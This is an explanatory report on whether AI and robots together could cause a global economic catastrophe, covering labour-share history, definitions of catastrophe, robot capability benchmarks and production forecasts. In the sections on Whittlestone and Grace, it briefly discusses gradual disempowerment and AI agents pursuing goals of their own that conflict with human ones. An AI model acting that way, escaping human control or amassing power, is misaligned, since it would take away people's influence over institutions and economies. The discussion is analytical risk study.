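# Could AI and Robots Together Cause a Global Economic or Social Catastrophe?

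## What is the scenario, and when would it count as a global catastrophe?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people would otherwise do by thinking, such as writing, translating, programming or planning. Robots are machines that handle and move physical objects. Each has already replaced some human labour. In this scenario, both advance until AI can do nearly everything a person can do through a computer and can also control robots well enough to do most physical work. Employers would then have little reason to pay people for either kind of work. Most households live on wages and many governments depend on taxing those wages, so if human labour lost most of its value within a few years, the damage could spread far beyond the workers who lost their jobs.

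The technology need not lead to a bad outcome. Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that within about a decade of all production being automated, the machines could give every person on Earth the living standard of a wealthy American. The worry is who would receive those goods. People who own no machines and can no longer sell their labour would depend on others being willing to share.

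### Why AI and robots matter together

AI without robots leaves physical work to people. A language model can explain how to replace a boiler, but a person still has to install it. If AI took over only office work, former office workers could look for jobs in construction, nursing or transport. More competition might lower wages there, but the jobs would still exist. Total production would also still depend on the number of human workers because, as Binder puts it, "you cannot manufacture new workers".

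Robots without good AI have the opposite weakness. Factories around the world use millions of industrial arms that are stronger and more precise than a human arm, but engineers have had to program every motion in advance. Fitting an arm into a production line also costs several times as much as the arm itself, according to Binder's more technical essay *The AI industrial explosion part 5*. That expense makes sense for welding the same car door thousands of times, but not for a repair shop where every job is different.

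An AI that could see, plan and correct its own mistakes would remove much of that expense. As evidence that the machines themselves are good enough, Binder points to remote manipulators, which people have used since the late 1940s to handle radioactive material, and later to build structures under water and perform surgery. These cases suggest that the machines are skilled enough, but they are much weaker evidence about cost, since operators used them mainly where a person could not go. The roboticist Rodney Brooks also doubts that present designs will acquire human dexterity, because they lack anything like the hand's sense of touch. Binder responds that most tasks do not need that much dexterity.

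*The AI industrial explosion part 5* sorts the tasks in the occupations that a self-expanding industrial economy would need. More than half are either unnecessary once machines do the work or could be done from a computer. About a third require movement and manual skill, and the rest involve operating vehicles and machines or reading instruments. These proportions describe construction, machining and heavy industry. They leave out most waiters, nurses and childminders, who make up a good part of the labour market but aren't needed to build more robots. An economy could therefore automate its production while many people still had jobs.

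In *The Industrial Explosion*, the research organisation Forethought expects cognitive work to be automated before physical work, with a stage in between when AI directs human labourers. During that stage, people who had lost office jobs to AI could move into physical work, until capable robots took over those jobs too.

In this report, *displacement* means that people lose tasks or jobs because machines now do them. A supermarket that installs self-service tills and keeps two of its six cashiers has displaced four, even if all four find other work the following week.

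The *labour share* is the fraction of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. If a country earns 100 and its workers receive 60, the labour share is 60 per cent. A falling share does not necessarily mean falling wages. If the share halves to 30 per cent while national income triples to 300, workers receive 90 in total, 50 per cent more than before.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work humans do, at a competitive cost. For example, a bookkeeping firm could use it to handle all of a client's accounts, including difficult phone calls, for less than an accountant would charge. A system that did the job equally well but cost ten times as much as an accountant would not count as AGI.

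*Full automation* is the limiting case in which machines can do every task needed for production, including making more machines. A factory that runs with nobody inside doesn't meet this definition if people still build the factory and repair its equipment. Under full automation, robots would also do that work, mine the ore and build the power station.

### From Ricardo to Whittlestone

The fear that machines will impoverish workers is about as old as industrial machinery. David Ricardo gave one of the earliest careful statements of it in a chapter he added to *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821. He had previously believed that labour-saving machines benefited everyone, since the capital they freed in one trade would be used to hire workers in another. In the new chapter, he withdrew that view as far as workers were concerned.

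His example is simple enough to follow in full. A capitalist has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 goes on wages. Each year his workers produce goods worth £15,000, which replaces the wages and leaves him £2,000 in profit. One year he sets half the workers to building a machine. They produce a machine worth £7,500, and the other half produce goods worth £7,500. The capitalist is exactly as rich as before and takes his usual £2,000. But only £5,500 is left to pay next year's wages. The fund for hiring workers has shrunk by 58 per cent, and its owner has lost nothing. (The labour share of output in this example falls only from 87 to 73 per cent, because output has fallen as well. The share alone can badly understate what has happened to workers.)

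Ricardo did not conclude that governments should discourage machines. He expected inventions to arrive gradually, and he thought cheaper goods would let capitalists save more and therefore hire again. He also pointed out that "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men", nor made without their labour. Full automation would remove that last reassurance without changing the rest of his argument. He also considered a farmer who replaces men with horses. The economist Wassily Leontief later reversed that example by comparing workers to the horses that engines replaced.

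More than a century later, during the Depression, John Maynard Keynes's *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) used the term "technological unemployment" for unemployment that arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. Keynes called this "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". He predicted that living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times higher within a hundred years, and that the change would come "gradually, not as a catastrophe". He worried about how people would fill their leisure, and suggested sharing out the remaining work in three-hour shifts, mostly to keep them contented. He largely assumed that the new wealth would reach them.

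In *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone questions that assumption. She starts with a US Senate hearing at which Senator Richard Blumenthal suggested to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Altman might have meant jobs when he warned about humanity's continued existence. People online mocked the senator for confusing unemployment with extinction, but Whittlestone asks whether the two are as different as they seem.

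Whittlestone's argument builds on research into gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose influence bit by bit, without a sudden seizure of power. If AI came to do most cognitive tasks more efficiently than people, it could shrink the economic role of human labour as a whole, whereas earlier machines moved workers from one kind of job to another. People would then have less influence over the economy, because they would contribute less to it and AI systems would make a growing share of its decisions. In the extreme case, the economy could become so well fitted to the needs of AI that it stopped maintaining the supply chains that keep people alive. She therefore thinks the neglected question is how to stop job displacement from leading to total disempowerment. Income support is only part of the answer, since it replaces lost income but does not restore people's influence.

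She acknowledges that the argument assumes AI will surpass people at most cognitive tasks, most valuable work will be automated, and people will fail to keep high-level control of the AI systems in the economy. A reader replying to her essay disputed the first assumption, arguing that reading and programming were once unknown as human abilities and that people using AI will find new ones nobody can now imagine. But the reader still thought the danger was real, because change may come too fast for people to adapt.

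The argument is also incomplete without robots. If AI did all the cognitive work but none of the physical work, people would still run the farms and repair the power lines. Because they could refuse to, they would have bargaining power until machines could do that work too.

In *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, Katja Grace (2026) expects AI that outcompetes people as workers to outcompete them at investing, persuasion and political strategy too. Unemployment would then be the most visible part of a general loss of power. If people lost only their jobs, she thinks the upheaval would be terrible but would probably not lead to extinction. For that, AI agents would also have to pursue goals of their own that conflict with human ones. If the machines were obedient, power would remain with whoever owned or commanded them, which could still be very bad for everyone else.

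### What counts as a global catastrophe

In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Nick Bostrom and Milan Cirkovic (2008) define a global catastrophic risk as one that might "inflict serious damage to human well-being on a global scale", and acknowledge that the definition is loose. Their candidates include economic collapse, worldwide tyranny, pandemics and volcanic eruptions. By their rough thresholds, an event that kills 10,000 people or costs $10 billion is too small to qualify, while one that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion qualifies even if some region escapes unharmed. They deliberately leave the range in between vague, although Seth Baum (2009), in *Review of Global Catastrophic Risks*, summarised their definition as a minimum of roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage.

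The money threshold is fairly easy to reach. *Financial Regulatory Reform* (2013), from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, reviewed studies of the 2007–2009 financial crisis and found estimates of lost output in the United States alone ranging from a few trillion dollars to more than $10 trillion. GAO explains that such studies compare what an economy produced with a benchmark such as its earlier trend. ThinkAdvisor's *How Bad Was Financial Crisis?* (2013) reports that economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas put the US cost at $6 trillion to $14 trillion, or $50,000 to $120,000 per household.

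Yet the crisis did not cause mass death in the United States, and may even have reduced mortality there. *Lives versus Livelihoods* (Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues, 2025) compared parts of the country that the recession hit hard with parts hit less. For every extra percentage point of unemployment, the death rate fell by 0.5 per cent. Applied to the national rise of 4.6 points, this implies a death rate 2.3 per cent lower for at least ten years. Cleaner air seems to have been an important reason. About three-quarters of the averted deaths were among people aged 65 and over, few of whom had lost a job.

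This finding is not very reassuring about automation. A comparison between places misses harm that affects the whole country equally, and Finkelstein and colleagues cite research on nearly three dozen countries over 200 years in which large recessions were associated with higher mortality. The air also became cleaner because economic activity fell, whereas factories would keep running and polluting if robots replaced the workers.

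A dollar total can also miss the harm completely. Suppose automation doubled a country's output while wages collapsed. Measured by lost output the damage would be zero, although most of the population might have no income. So it helps to separate three grades of harm:

- **Severe economic loss:** people lose income on a scale of trillions of dollars, but they survive and keep the means to recover, as most did after 2009.
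- **Mass death:** some 10 million people or more die, whether from hunger, disease or violence. Bostrom and Cirkovic's historical examples include the Spanish flu and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward.
- **Lasting loss of control:** people permanently lose the ability to influence the institutions that govern their lives. This need not involve any deaths, and a population could be comfortable and powerless.

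The worst cases of lasting loss of control would also be existential risks, which Bostrom and Cirkovic define as threats to end Earth-originating intelligent life or to reduce its quality permanently and drastically. Severe economic loss can lead to these graver harms because, as they observe, much of the damage in many kinds of disaster comes from later effects on social order. But it need not, and evidence that AI could cause a deep recession is only weak evidence that AI could kill millions. Bostrom and Cirkovic's chart of risks places a recession in a single country outside the catastrophic zone.

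### The chain of claims

For AI and robots together to cause a global catastrophe through the economy, several things would have to be true:

1. Robots become capable of most physical work.
2. Companies build them in large numbers, cheaply enough to compete with human wages.
3. Human labour loses value faster than new work appears.
4. Incomes, institutions or political rights fail as a result, and governments do not repair the failure in time.
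5. The damage is global.

A scenario that depends on a long chain of claims is less likely than it sounds. If each of the five claims had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole chain would have a chance of about 33 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it would be about 3 per cent. These numbers are only illustrations, but this is why somebody can find every step plausible and still think the outcome unlikely. The chances are conditional because the claims affect one another. If robots turned out to be both capable and cheap, for example, companies would have a strong reason to build them quickly, so the second claim is much more likely once the first is true.

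The third claim is about the value of work, which is easy to confuse with the number of jobs. In February 2026, *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* responded to the writer David Oks, who had argued that fears of AI job loss were overblown. It argued that Oks could be right that people will stay employed, but workers could still end up structurally worse off. A low unemployment rate would therefore not disprove the claim. The claim is also about relative speed, as it was for Keynes, because an amount of automation that might be harmless over sixty years might be ruinous if it happened in six.

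The fourth claim is easier to satisfy than it looks, because any one of the three failures would make it true. But deliberate action also has the most scope to prevent the scenario at this step, because a government could tax the owners of machines and pay everyone else.

AI could cause severe economic loss just by displacing office workers, even before robots can do much. A lasting loss of control would be harder to bring about without capable robots, because as long as the owners of AI need other people to grow food, keep the power on or serve as soldiers, those people can resist by refusing.

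## How close are robots to doing most physical work?

As of late 2026, robots carry passengers through cities, haul ore in remote mines and pick thousands of kinds of goods from warehouse shelves. They still cannot do most jobs that need hands, especially in places that haven't been set up for them. People will keep the bargaining power that comes from being needed for as long as this remains true.

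### How a robot learns a task

Most of the newer robots learn by imitation. A person first steers the robot through a task by remote control (*teleoperation*), for example by moving a second copy of the robot by hand while the first one follows, or by wearing a virtual-reality headset and holding a controller in each hand. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson's description of the routine, in which the operator records an activity of 10 to 30 seconds, then repeats it hundreds of times. Each recording matches camera images to the operator's movements.

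Engineers then use these recordings to train a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), an AI model that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. Many VLAs start from a model that has already learned from pictures and text on the web, so they can tell a towel from a shirt before anyone shows them how to fold either. The US start-up Physical Intelligence built its π0.7 model this way. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, π0.7 combines an open Google language model of 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) with a part of 860 million parameters that generates the motions.

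Some systems add a more general model that plans. If someone asks a robot to put a sweet potato in an air fryer, the planner breaks the request into steps, such as opening the basket and picking up the potato, and the VLA carries them out one at a time. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a system in which the VLA can also receive a computer-generated picture of how the scene should look after the step. Google DeepMind's planning model is Gemini Robotics ER 2. Hansen and Xu's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) presents it as a large advance in understanding video, using tools and coordinating several robots.

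One reason for splitting the work is speed. Berman, Ilie and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic estimated in *Claude plays robotics* (2026) that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands a second. The large language models they tested could produce one command every 2.5 to 5 seconds. A model that slow can choose what the robot does next, but a faster system has to keep the robot upright.

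After the first round of training, engineers watch where the robot fails, record more demonstrations of those cases and train again. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes companies in several industries using this loop to deal with problems as different as an inside-out garment and an ingredient that would not stay in its scoop. After four days of this process, a two-armed robot at a company called Almond was smoothing the edges of parts that go into the robot itself.

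### Fourteen tasks in early 2026

A video of a robot folding a shirt doesn't show how reliably it can do so. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, assessed what robots can do dependably across 14 tasks, counting only robots that work without human control. Robots had reached ordinary commercial use in two tasks, picking varied items in warehouses and inspecting things under water. Food delivery and carrying a person through a large building were at the pilot stage. The other ten tasks, including all six household tasks, were mostly confined to the lab.

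| Task | Stage | Reliability | Speed | Transfer to new settings or objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied warehouse items | Commercial use | Over 99%, according to roboticists | Close to human | Many kinds of object, but in a fixed workplace |
| Delivering food | Pilot | High, though wheeled robots sometimes get stuck | About 7 km/h on wheels | Small zones in a handful of cities |
| Sorting parcels on a conveyor | Works in the lab | 95% over one hour, according to the maker | About 4 times slower than a person | Not shown |
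| Folding laundry | Works in the lab | 95% for T-shirts and shorts, 75% for harder items such as jeans | Often 5 to 10 times slower | Shown in new homes and with new garments |
| Inserting keys and other small objects | Severe limits in the lab | Often low or unclear | 3 to 5 times slower | Not shown |
| Assembling flat-pack furniture | Early research | Only fragments attempted | Unknown | Not shown |

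Rivière and Denain found that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but they consider this a lesser problem because a robot can work 20 hours a day. That argument holds only for the faster robots. In 20 hours, a robot three times slower than a person does nearly seven hours' worth of human work, close to a full shift, while one ten times slower does two hours' worth.

Robot prices range widely, and cheap robots cannot yet do much useful work. The Chinese company Unitree sells a humanoid (roughly human-shaped) robot for $13,500. While watering plants in the demonstration that Rivière and Denain reviewed, it poured some of the water onto the leaves and the floor. Figure's humanoid costs $130,000. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which is not a humanoid, costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000. It appears to unload heavy boxes faster than a person, but an employee has to bring it to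 the right spot first.

Rivière and Denain judge that the main obstacle is transfer, the ability to handle new objects, places and tasks without much retraining. Physical Intelligence has shown a robot unlocking a door with a key, but the robot turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had practised on that lock. Employers who need one motion repeated all day can already buy an industrial machine. Much of a human worker's value lies in being able to adapt to unfamiliar situations.

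Moving around is easier for robots than handling objects because small errors matter less. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. This is why vehicles and delivery robots have advanced further than household robots. It also means that success at driving is poor evidence that robots will soon be able to do plumbing.

### Newer models and their limits

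Two months after Epoch's review, Physical Intelligence reported some progress on transfer. Its researchers asked π0.7 to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task for which they had collected no demonstrations. They later searched the training data and found two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some related recordings from a public dataset. Given only the request, the robot made a few false starts and completed part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. After the researchers trained the planner on that coaching, the robot could do the job on its own with no further teleoperation.

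π0.7 also folded laundry with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although its developers had recorded folding only on a much smaller robot. It succeeded about as often as expert operators with an average of 375 hours' experience did on their first attempt at controlling the heavy arms. The company ran these tests on its own product, but they address the weakness that Epoch found most important. They also suggest that spoken instruction could replace some of the slow work of recording demonstrations.

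Google DeepMind has meanwhile moved from controlling robot arms to controlling whole robots. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a model in July that controls a robot from its feet to its fingertips. *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the model could make a humanoid walk across a room and tidy up, but that dexterity still lagged. In November the company released a successor, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents as more dexterous, more reliable and safer.

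All these models had training in robotics. Berman and colleagues tested general language models without it. In one test, a model controlled a simulated arm in a kitchen for tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. It received images and readings from the gripper, and chose every movement itself. The researchers paused the simulation while the model computed, so slowness did not count against it. Even so, success rates ranged from zero to 5.5 per cent. In a separate test, no model ever got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor.

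The results improved greatly when a VLA proposed the movements and the language model could accept, change or replace them. On 40 familiar kitchen tasks, however, the VLA did worse with every language model than it did alone, partly because the language models overrode movements that would have worked. They were more useful on three new tasks that the VLA could not do at all, where the strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in a significant share of attempts. A language model therefore seems to help most on tasks the robot has never practiced, which is also where today's robots are weakest.

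Much of the difficulty was in locating objects. Berman and colleagues gave the models a cursor to move over the gripper camera's image, which showed what object was at that point and how far away it was. On a set of ten tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate without a VLA from 6 to 32 per cent. In tests on a real four-legged robot that already had a walking controller, one model steered the robot into a small bin it had described as out of the way. Another steered it towards the target's reflection in a glass door until somebody stopped the robot. No model completed a full lap of the office corridors.

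Companies have since released newer models, and Berman and colleagues found that reliability was improving with each generation. But the tests show that a model can be good at writing and programming but still lack the spatial sense needed to get around an office. This fits Forethought's expectation that cognitive work will be automated first.

### Robots in paid work

The most widely used autonomous robots are vehicles. Waymo's driverless taxis operate in more than ten US cities and have driven hundreds of millions of kilometres. But Binder notes in *The AI industrial explosion part 5* that the company has to map each new city and adapt its software before it can start there. Mining companies use thousands of self-driving trucks on sites that are simpler than city streets, with repetitive routes and few strangers.

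Among humanoids, Agility Robotics' Digit has one of the longer records of paid work. New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)* (2026) reports that it moved more than 100,000 totes, or plastic crates, for the logistics company GXO. A person moving one tote every 20 seconds would move 100,000 in about 14 working weeks. The containers are also standard, and the customer can arrange the workplace around the robot. The job shows that a humanoid can do one simple task for a paying customer, which is far from replacing a warehouse worker who also clears spills, fixes labels and finds missing stock.

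Amazon offers better evidence because of its scale. *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that most of the company's more than a million robots carry shelves and goods, and only a few thousand are arms that can pick up products or parcels. According to the article, one of these arms, Vulcan, which reaches into crowded shelves, tried to take out 5,157 items in the first three months of 2025 and succeeded with 4,690, or 90.9 per cent. The system passed about 19 per cent of requests to people because it could not plan a way to reach the item. If Vulcan's attempts came only from the remaining requests, it fetched roughly 73 per cent of the items requested.

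That is well below the reliability of over 99 per cent that roboticists described to Rivière and Denain. Vulcan may have improved in the intervening year, and the roboticists were talking about warehouse robots more generally. Their figure may also exclude items that a robot never tried to pick. Those items matter to an employer too, because somebody still has to fetch them, and at Amazon passing an item to a person can mean an extra trip for a whole shelf.

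Reliability largely determines how many jobs a robot replaces. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a robot using one of Physical Intelligence's models packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse. At that pace, a robot that succeeds 99 per cent of the time needs help once or twice an hour, so one person could look after many robots. At 91 per cent, it needs help about 15 times an hour, so a person would have to stay close by.

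Amazon still plans to more than double its number of robotic arms in 2026. BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026) reports that one of its new mobile robots responds to conversational instructions. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented a system of several coordinated arms in October 2025, but according to a note added the following February, Amazon no longer uses the system in its operations, though it has kept the underlying technology.

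Older robots could not handle soft materials, but newer ones have begun to do so when the items are uniform. Rivière and Denain report that Dyna Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and that 99 per cent were acceptable. The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs, and claims 99 per cent reliability at human speed. CATL's claim is more impressive because the connectors hang from flexible cables that twist and sag, though it covers only one operation in one company's factories.

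Homes remain much harder for robots. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, describes AI's move into physical spaces as still early. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports the index's finding that robots fail at roughly 88 per cent of household tasks. RoboHorizon describes a laundry robot at a commercial cleaner's that worked without help 92 per cent of the time. Both figures can be true, because a robot can be good at the one task it has practised and fail at nearly everything else in a house.

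### Would AGI solve robotics?

All of this concerns today's AI. Binder argues that an AGI able to do any remote job could also do physical work by operating machines remotely. People can usually operate an unfamiliar machine passably within hours and proficiently within months. An AI that learned equally well could do the same, so engineers would mainly have to supply it with suitable machines.

His breakdown of the tasks in a self-expanding industrial economy suggests how much work this would cover. He estimated the mix of jobs from US data on what industries buy from one another, and arrived at these shares:

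- **Over half** are unneeded or remote. The remote tasks are mostly routine paperwork, data collection and coordination.
- **6 per cent** consist of operating machines such as cranes, where sensors and an AI could replace the person in the cab.
- **8 per cent** consist of reading instruments, measuring parts or inspecting things. Fixed sensors could do much of this, and small drones could reach the rest.
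- **33 per cent** require movement and manual skill.

About half of that manual work is in factories, where engineers can control the surroundings. Another 32 per cent is outdoor work such as construction. The remaining 18 per cent is maintenance and repair, which is about 6 per cent of all labour in this imagined economy.

The breakdown makes the problem look smaller than "all physical work" suggests, but it relies partly on Binder's own judgment. Official statistics supply the mix of jobs, while the claim that machines could do them is largely his. For instance, he did not grade the construction tasks one by one, but expects machines to manage them because the work is coarse and heavy.

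Anthropic's tests do not refute Binder's argument, because a system that gets lost in a corridor is not AGI by his definition. But they show how much the argument depends on that strict definition. People might well start to use "AGI" for an AI that could run an accounts department but not operate a crane, and Binder's conclusion would not apply to it.

#### Touch

Brooks has worked on robot hands since the 1970s, and he thinks most humanoid companies are training their machines on the wrong information. The smooth skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 receptors for light touch, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Video of a hand at work doesn't record what these receptors sense. In an experiment he describes, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled and dropped matches and took about four times as long.

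The people who build these robots often reply that AI can learn dexterity from huge amounts of data, as it learned speech, vision and language. Brooks answers that those successes depended on earlier engineering. Telephone engineers had spent decades working out which parts of a sound signal a listener needs. Cameras already recorded images in a form that people elsewhere could understand, and writing did the same for language. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch and play it back. In September 2025, Brooks concluded that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. He acknowledges that he has a commercial interest, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked why it bothers when humanoids are coming.

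The results of an informal test have since partly contradicted Brooks. In 2025 Holson, who works with him, listed challenges for humanoids, such as using a key and spreading peanut butter, that he thought would need more than cameras and simple grippers. Physical Intelligence completed most of them within months, without force sensing. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson admits that he "wildly underestimated" what was possible with vision alone. But Rivière and Denain put the average success rate on these tasks at around 52 per cent, and it is not clear that more video alone would raise that to the 99 per cent that a factory might want.

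CATL's battery line challenges Brooks's forecast more directly. If its humanoids really plug in loose cables as fast and as reliably as people do, and save money doing it, then robots can already do what he predicted would take ten years.

Binder replies that most tasks do not need such dexterity, and points to people who use split-hook prostheses. These have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and give almost no sense of touch, yet people farm, weld and work in construction with them. Engineers can also bolt a hammer or welding torch to a robot's arm, so the robot does not need to hold it. The match experiment partly supports him too, since the woman did eventually light the match. She took four times as long as normal, but some robots are already worth using at similarly reduced speeds.

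Brooks and Binder are partly arguing about different machines. Brooks criticises the promise that a humanoid could take over a person's job without any change to the workplace. In Binder's automated economy, workplaces would change wherever that was easier. Humanoids could disappoint for years while less familiar machines take over much of the work in factories.

#### The shortage of robot data

Language models learned from text that people had already written, but there was no comparable store of robot movements. Building one by teleoperation is slow because each hour of recording takes an hour of a person's time. Even thousands of demonstrations may not teach a robot to do one task reliably. Google DeepMind used 2,000 demonstrations to teach a robot to lace a neatly arranged shoe, and the robot succeeded 70 per cent of the time. With messier shoes, it succeeded 40 per cent of the time after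 3,000 demonstrations.

Companies are trying several ways around this. Dyna Robotics (2026) announced a model trained on more than a million hours of first-person video, equal to about 170 years of waking life. Physical Intelligence has reported that robots learn more from videos of people as the models grow larger. Its π0.7 model also learns from robots' clumsy attempts without copying them, because the training data labels them as slow or poor.

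Robots also produce data as they work. Ten thousand of them working 20 hours a day would record a million hours in five days, so the data shortage could ease quickly once companies had large fleets. How much this helped would depend on the variety of the work, since a million hours of moving identical totes would teach a robot very little about boilers. Unless the robots had better sensors in their fingers, the recordings would also still lack the touch data that Brooks considers essential.

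In March 2025, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, described the problem as "a few-years-away", according to Scientific American. Six months later, Brooks wrote of more than a decade. Both have a commercial interest in their forecasts, since Huang sells chips to robot makers and Brooks competes with some of them. By October 2026, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, researchers still saw data and reliability as obstacles, and humanoids remained far from general-purpose.

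#### Repairs and loose wires

Maintenance is hard to automate because breakdowns are unpredictable. A repairer has to find the fault, reach it through whatever is built around it, and sometimes undo a connector by feel behind a panel. Binder thinks AGI would handle the diagnosis, which is a matter of reasoning. For the physical part, he suggests that a machine could replace the whole faulty unit, leaving the old one to be repaired on an open bench. Airlines and data centres already swap out faulty units this way.

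Assembling wire harnesses, the bundles of cables that run through cars and other machines, is harder to automate, and people still do nearly all of it by hand. Machines can cut, strip and crimp the wires, but none can lay out a whole harness. The cables take no fixed shape, almost every version is different, and labour has so far cost less than automation. Binder admits that nobody has solved this, but he hopes that AI models trained on video are getting better at predicting how floppy things move. CATL's robots, which can plug in cables, are a small step towards automating harness assembly, although threading dozens of cables through a frame is harder.

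Overall, he guesses that if someone tried to automate all production today with AGI in charge, a few per cent of the tasks would be impossible. A larger share would be possible but awkward, because the equipment was designed for human hands. He expects people to keep doing the hardest tasks during the build-up.

Engineers can design a new factory so that a robot can reach every bolt, but they cannot easily do the same for a hundred-year-old house or an old hospital. Electricians and plumbers who work in such buildings might keep their jobs for years after new factories have stopped needing people.

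## How fast could robots be built in large numbers?

A company can release software to millions of people in a day, but factories have to build every robot. Even a robot that could do most physical work would barely affect the world's workforce until there were tens of millions of them. As long as people still run the factories, the time needed to build that many depends mostly on how fast manufacturers can expand today's tiny output.

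### Output in 2026

The market research firm IDC estimates that manufacturers shipped nearly 25,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, compared with about 18,500 in the whole of 2025. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports IDC's estimate that about 70 per cent of the 2026 shipments went to research labs, schools, exhibitions and government centres that collect training data. Around 30 per cent, or roughly 7,500 robots, went into practical work, up from about 16 per cent in 2025. That is a very small number compared with the world's billions of manual workers.

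Nobody has an exact count. TechNode (2026) reports shipments of about 19,100 humanoids for the same six months, while ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites a Chinese industry alliance that claims more than 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. The counts also differ on what the robots are used for. In the one TechNode reports, industrial and commercial uses make up more than 70 per cent of shipments, nearly the reverse of IDC's finding. The analysts may disagree about whether a robot that dances in a shopping centre is in commercial use. Another research firm, Counterpoint, counted just over 22,000 shipments. According to 杨 (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*, manufacturing took 13 per cent of these and logistics 5 per cent, so about 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses.

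Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, reports that Chinese companies supplied about 95 per cent of the humanoid robots in IDC's count and that Chinese customers bought about 78 per cent of them.

HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* gives Counterpoint's figures of more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter and more than 38,000 for the year so far, with most of the growth coming from theme parks, shops and public venues. The third-quarter figure was about 45 per cent above the average of the previous two quarters. At that pace, output doubles roughly every eight months.

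Tesla has much larger plans. It has turned part of its car factory in Fremont, California, into a line designed to make a million Optimus humanoids a year, and it hopes eventually to make 10 million a year in Texas, according to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026). But in September, *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) reported that Tesla was building only several hundred a week, that the hands were breaking and that suppliers could not keep up. In October, Elon Musk told investors that Tesla would need at least a year to reach 20,000 a week, or about a million a year, Sellers reports. Musk expects sales to other companies to start around the end of 2027.

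IDC now forecasts more than 750,000 humanoids a year by 2030, up from the 510,000 that IDC (2026) forecast in April. A forecast that rises by about half in five months is an unreliable guide to the end of the decade, and we can't infer from it what would happen if robots suddenly became good enough for most jobs.

### Growth after a breakthrough

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, take up that question for Epoch AI. They start from what the world made in 2025:

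| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | Research and marketing |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months | Inspection, security and surveillance |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years | Electronics and car factories |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | About 3.5 years | Mostly vacuuming floors |
| Drones | 16 million | About 2.7 years | Varied, with a recent surge in military use |

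If production of humanoid robots kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 75 million a year in 2031. Denain and Rivière put little trust in that projection, because going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Most current buyers also don't need the robots to do useful work.

Their main scenario instead assumes a *demand shock* at the end of 2027, when robots become able to do most manual tasks and demand for them becomes almost unlimited. They assume that by then humanoid output would have slowed to doubling every nine months and reached about 200,000 a year. Counterpoint's latest figures fit this well. Third-quarter output was equivalent to 64,000 a year, and doubling every nine months from there gives about 230,000 a year by the end of 2027.

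To estimate how much a shock would speed up production growth, Denain and Rivière looked at wars. American fighter plane output grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8 a year during it, making the yearly growth factor 2.2 times as large. For Soviet tanks, the factor rose from 1.32 to 1.91, making it about 1.4 times as large. They use a range of 1.4 to 2.2, although some cases fall outside it. American synthetic rubber output went from no growth to more than quadrupling each year, but building that industry from almost nothing still took four years.

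Doubling every nine months means growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 gives 3.5, and by 2.2 gives 5.5. After three years at those rates, production would rise from 200,000 humanoids a year to between 9 million and 34 million, close to Denain and Rivière's range of 10 to 30 million.

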